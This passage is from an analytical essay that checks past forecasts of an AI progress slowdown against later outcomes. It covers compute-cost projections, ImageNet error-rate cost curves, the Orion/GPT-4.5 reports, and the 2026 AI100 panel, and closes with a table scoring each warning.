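| May 2023 | $13.25 billion, as much as finding the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | About $450 billion, the Apollo programme's yearly share of GDP |
| June 2026 | The GDP of the United States |

Cheaper chips would have moved the last date only slightly, to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years and to May 2027 if it doubled every two. The supply of chips set a similar limit. CSET's *AI and Compute* calculates that by December 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Even if the estimated number of chips was wrong by a factor of ten, that date would move by only a year, because the trend line rose more than tenfold a year.

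Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest, and thought it might have broken already. They were right on both counts. By their own figures, GPT-3 was at less than a fifth of the trend value for its release date, or about eight months behind the trend. Their warning therefore came about a year and a half after the first visible sign of the break, too late to be much use as an early warning.

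They also forecast the cost of GPT-4, defined as a model with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3. They estimated that it would need at least 3.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and cost about $200 million. This was fairly close for a forecast made more than a year before GPT-4's release. OpenAI later said it had spent $100 million on the model. In 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 needed about as much compute as they had estimated for GPT-4, and renting that compute would have cost about $55 million.

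They said that capability progress would not stop, but they doubted that better methods could fully make up for slower growth in compute. Between 2012 and 2018, better methods had cut the compute needed to match one early image classifier by a factor of 25, while the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold. The slowdown they expected in capability progress did not happen. Growth in training compute fell to about fivefold a year, but capability growth sped up in 2024.

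### The cost of lower error rates

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) compared progress with computing power in five fields, including image recognition and translation. It found that progress relied heavily on computing power in all five and extrapolated the relationship to lower error rates.

Their best-known example is ImageNet, a test in which a program has to identify what a photograph shows. The best systems at the time made errors on about 11.5% of the images, according to Synced (2020). *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) reports that reducing that to 5% would take 100,000 times as much compute, and Gradient Flow's *One Simple Chart* gives the projected cost as $100 billion. Reaching 1% would cost more than $100 quintillion.

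In these figures, cutting the error from 5% to 1%, a fivefold reduction, multiplies the cost by a billion, so the cost rises with roughly the 13th power of the reduction in error. Halving the error would take about 8,000 times as much compute. Thompson and colleagues concluded that progress along these lines was rapidly becoming economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable, and that further progress would need dramatically more efficient methods.

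The ImageNet projection is untested because nobody has spent $100 billion on classifying photographs. Developers had already moved their largest training runs to other tasks. Even on ImageNet, record results did not require very large runs. CSET noted in January 2022 that the best image classifier of the time had trained for only two days on 512 of Google's chips.

The broader conclusion was half right. Researchers did find much more efficient methods, but developers also kept scaling up. The cost of the largest training run has grown at least 40-fold since GPT-3, and capability has grown with it. If "rapidly" meant within a few years, the warning was at least six years too early.

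One reason may be the choice of data. A critic on the Alignment Forum objected that the first version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* ignored existing research on scaling laws. The critic was also unimpressed by the July 2022 version, which acknowledged this research but defended a very different approach. Scaling laws are fitted to models that differ in size but share a method. Published systems from different years differ in many other ways, so a trend line fitted to them doesn't isolate the effect of compute.

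### A cost curve that users had already beaten

Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, avoided this problem by using a curve from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report that showed how models of increasing size did on short programming problems. OpenAI had plotted a complicated measure of success against compute. Lohn converted the measure of success into the chance of solving a problem, and compute into the cost of training, assuming that GPT-4 had cost $100 million.

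| Training cost | Chance that a program works |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% |
| $100 million | 74% |
| $1 billion | About 80% |
| $1 trillion | About 91% |
| More than $1 quadrillion | 94.4% |

The last row was the actual record when Lohn was writing. Someone had reached it by adapting GPT-4, without training a larger model. The curve was therefore out of date as a forecast of the best scores before publication. Lohn said so, and took it as evidence that ingenuity can achieve more than large-scale investment. The comparison is not exact, because the curve covers only 23 fairly easy problems and the record covers the whole test. But GPT-4 scored lower on the whole test than on those problems, at 67%, which makes the record more impressive.

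A cost curve like this holds the method constant, so it can accurately predict what a bigger model would do when used in the same way and still be a poor guide to what users will achieve.

Lohn also warned that developers were losing interest in ever larger models. The time between successive GPT models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000, and OpenAI said it was not training GPT-5. A line with a bend fit the growth of training compute far better than a straight line did. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were hundreds or thousands of times as popular as larger ones on Hugging Face, a site where people download models.

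The bend was real, but it was the same break Lohn and Musser had described two years earlier. Training compute has kept growing fast since then, and hyperscalers' capex rose about fivefold between 2023 and 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 877 days after GPT-4. If the gap between GPT models had doubled again, GPT-5 would have arrived in September 2028. The download counts were misleading because the most capable models are not available on Hugging Face, a bias Lohn acknowledged.

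The timing of *Scaling AI* was also unlucky. It appeared in December 2023, near the end of the longest lull in Epoch AI's data, when the frontier rose only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Over the year after publication, the best models without reasoning gained 11 points. The lull may be partly measurement error, since the 90% interval for GPT-4's score is more than nine points wide.

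### Orion and the reports of late 2024

In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Orion, had fallen short of expectations in internal tests. Days later Reuters and Bloomberg reported that several leading developers were getting diminishing returns from larger models. TIME collected the reactions. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said that gains from bigger models had plateaued. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, thought the industry had hit the wall he had been warning about since 2022. Anthropic said it had seen no deviation from scaling laws, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that "there is no wall".

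Nearly everyone involved had something at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic needed investors to believe in further progress, while Sutskever's new company had less computing power than its rivals and would benefit if scale mattered less.

Sparks (2024) gave a stronger warning than most in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*. He wrote that there was growing evidence that explosive growth in AI might be ending, and that the industry would have to rethink its methods or face a third AI winter.

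Outsiders had no scores for Orion, but they had access to two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which OpenAI had released in September. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, told TIME that people at the leading companies had expected far too much. Another hundredfold increase in compute, like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, might need up to a million chips, more than any existing cluster had.

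OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. These are the scores in Epoch AI's September 2026 edition.

| Model | Released | Reasoning model? | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | No | 126.2 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | Yes | 136.6 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | Yes | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | No | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Yes | 150.0 |

#### A correct warning about one method

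GPT-4.5 came out ten weeks after o1 but scored five points lower, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. OpenAI staff reportedly called o1-preview "GPT-4o with reasoning", which suggests a base model similar in scale to GPT-4. If so, OpenAI gained more by teaching a medium-sized model to reason than by pre-training a much larger one.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it scored 12.4 points higher five months later. OpenAI seems to have decided that its computing power was more useful elsewhere.

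Cheaper models provide further evidence that GPT-4.5's extra pre-training achieved little. In March 2025 DeepSeek updated its low-cost V3 model, and the new version scored 137.1, only half a point below GPT-4.5. In April OpenAI's GPT-4.1, another model without reasoning, scored 137.5. Later models can learn from the outputs of better ones, so these comparisons probably understate what the extra pre-training achieved. Still, a model trained with much more compute should have stayed ahead for more than a few weeks.

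The reports appeared more than three months before anyone outside OpenAI could test the model. That is a useful lead time, but the warning came from leaks about internal tests, not from spending data.

It is harder to show that pre-training had become less productive, because GPT-4.5 scored slightly above the trend for models without reasoning. A straight line through the nine earlier record-setting models of this kind predicts a score of 134.9 for GPT-4.5's release date, and the model scored 2.7 points higher.

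GPT-4.5 being ahead of schedule doesn't rule out weaker returns, because OpenAI may have used an unusually large amount of compute to train it. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* describes a test of whether a model did worse than its scaling law predicted. That test can be roughly applied here if GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Cunningham and colleagues took a slope of 4.5 ECI points per doubling of training compute from Epoch's data. At that rate, GPT-4.5 should have scored 15 points higher than GPT-4, but it scored 11.4 points higher. The shortfall of 3.6 points is smaller than the combined measurement error of about five.

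The same slope also predicts larger gains than the whole series showed. With training compute growing fivefold a year, it implies more than ten points a year from compute alone, but the best models without reasoning gained about six. Any shortfall was therefore not unique to Orion. The public evidence supports the claim that pre-training had become a worse investment than reasoning, but it doesn't establish that returns on pre-training had suddenly dropped.

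#### A false alarm about overall progress

When the Orion reports appeared, the highest score of any released model was o1-mini's 136.6. The highest score rose to 153.1 a year later and to 162.5 in June 2026, 19 months after the reports, which was slightly above its trend line. Anyone who took the reports as a sign of a general slowdown in AI progress would have been badly wrong.

Sutskever's warning can be defended as applying only to pre-training, because he was talking about bigger models. Other warnings were broader. Marcus told TIME that "now it seems like we are stuck", and Sparks talked of another AI winter.

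It was also foreseeable that reasoning models could keep progress going. They were already public when the reports appeared, and Epoch AI had published an analysis in July 2023 of how developers could use more compute after training instead of during it. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch, told TIME that every tenfold increase in scale requires new innovations, which need not mean slower progress overall. In November 2024, a well-informed analyst could have cautiously concluded that developers had a better use for their compute, because o1-preview beat GPT-4o on several benchmarks, though it did worse on others.

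The episode is also a problem for measures based on training compute. Between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, compute probably fell while capability rose, which would make the elasticity for that period negative. Between o1 and GPT-4.5, the score fell, probably despite a large increase in compute. Neither result helps predict future progress. An analyst would have needed separate compute figures for pre-training and reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has published neither.

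Both readings are valid because developers can move money to whichever method gives the best return. Weakening returns on one method slow frontier progress only when developers have no good substitute.

### The Stanford panel's claim

The latest prominent warning comes from the third report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), published on 10 November 2026. AI100 asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the 12 panellists credit scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but now see a shortage of new, high-quality data and consider compute for frontier models too expensive. They expect the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

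It is too early to judge this claim, because even if capability growth had halved on the day of publication, the ECI would probably not show it until about May 2027. Early evidence leans against a slowdown. Five days before publication, METR reported, without much confidence, that it saw no sign of major data or compute obstacles at Anthropic over the next 12 months.

The claim will also be hard to score because, like the Orion reports, it could refer to the method or to overall progress. Developers began shifting towards longer reasoning in 2024. If that shift continues and the frontier keeps rising by 14 ECI points a year, the panel will have been right about the method, but there will have been no slowdown. A fair test needs two dated questions, such as whether, at the end of 2028, training compute for the leading models is still growing fivefold a year and whether the frontier is rising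 by less than seven ECI points a year. Outsiders can't currently answer the compute question for closed models.

### How the warnings scored

| Warning | Measure | Prediction | Outcome | Lead or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, July 2018 | Cost of the largest run | Compute trend ends between 2022 and 2028 | Trend broke by 2020 | Right, but not because of cost |
| Garfinkel, February 2019 | Growth in compute against results | Capability soon slows | No lasting slowdown by 2026 | False alarm for more than seven years |
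| Thompson and colleagues, July 2020 | Compute needed for lower error rates | Progress along current lines soon becomes unsustainable | Methods improved, but scaling also continued | Half right, at least six years early |
| Lohn and Musser, January 2022 | Cost and supply of chips | Compute trend breaks well before 2026 | Trend had already broken | Right, about 18 months late |
| Lohn, December 2023 | Success rate against training cost | $1 billion buys about 80%, $1 trillion about 91% | Record already 94.4% | Overtaken before publication |
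| Lohn, December 2023 | Training compute, release gaps and downloads | Drive for larger models weakens | Compute kept growing about fivefold a year | False alarm |
| Orion reports, November 2024 | Internal tests | Larger pre-training runs disappoint | GPT-4.5 scored below o1 | Probably right, by more than three months |
| Orion reports, read more broadly | Internal tests | AI progress slows | Frontier rose 16 points in a year | False alarm for at least 19 months |
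| AI100 panel, November 2026 | Data and cost | Scaling reaches its limits | Not yet decided | – |

The forecasts about compute did better than those about capability, none of which has come true. This is some reason to watch inputs for signs that their growth is slowing, but the table is weak evidence about warnings in general.

These warnings are the ones people remember, not a random sample. People repeat striking numbers, such as a training run costing as much as US GDP, while cautious forecasts and correct ones made inside companies mostly disappear. People on each side also remember the cases that suit them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November 2024 that people had argued against further scaling at every stage, and that he had seen this often enough to expect scaling to continue.

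In 1984, the AI researchers Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky warned a conference that excessive hype would lead to another AI winter. Sparks recounts how the market for specialised AI computers collapsed within three years, after cheaper workstations could do the same work. The warning was correct about funding and came early enough to act on. But it was based on the memory of an earlier bust rather than any measure of returns, and the output of papers and patents may hardly have slowed.

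The bigger difficulty is that AI has had very few real slowdowns to predict. Since 2018 the only candidate is the lull of 2023, which lasted less than a year and may be partly a measurement error. In a period without a slowdown, every warning is a false alarm, and even a perfect indicator would have no correct warnings. If the chance of a lasting slowdown were the same every year, eight years without one would be consistent with an annual chance as high as 31%, at the 95% confidence level.

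The rows in the table are also not all independent tests. Lohn wrote or co-wrote three of them, four draw on the same history of training compute, and two interpret the same reports about Orion.
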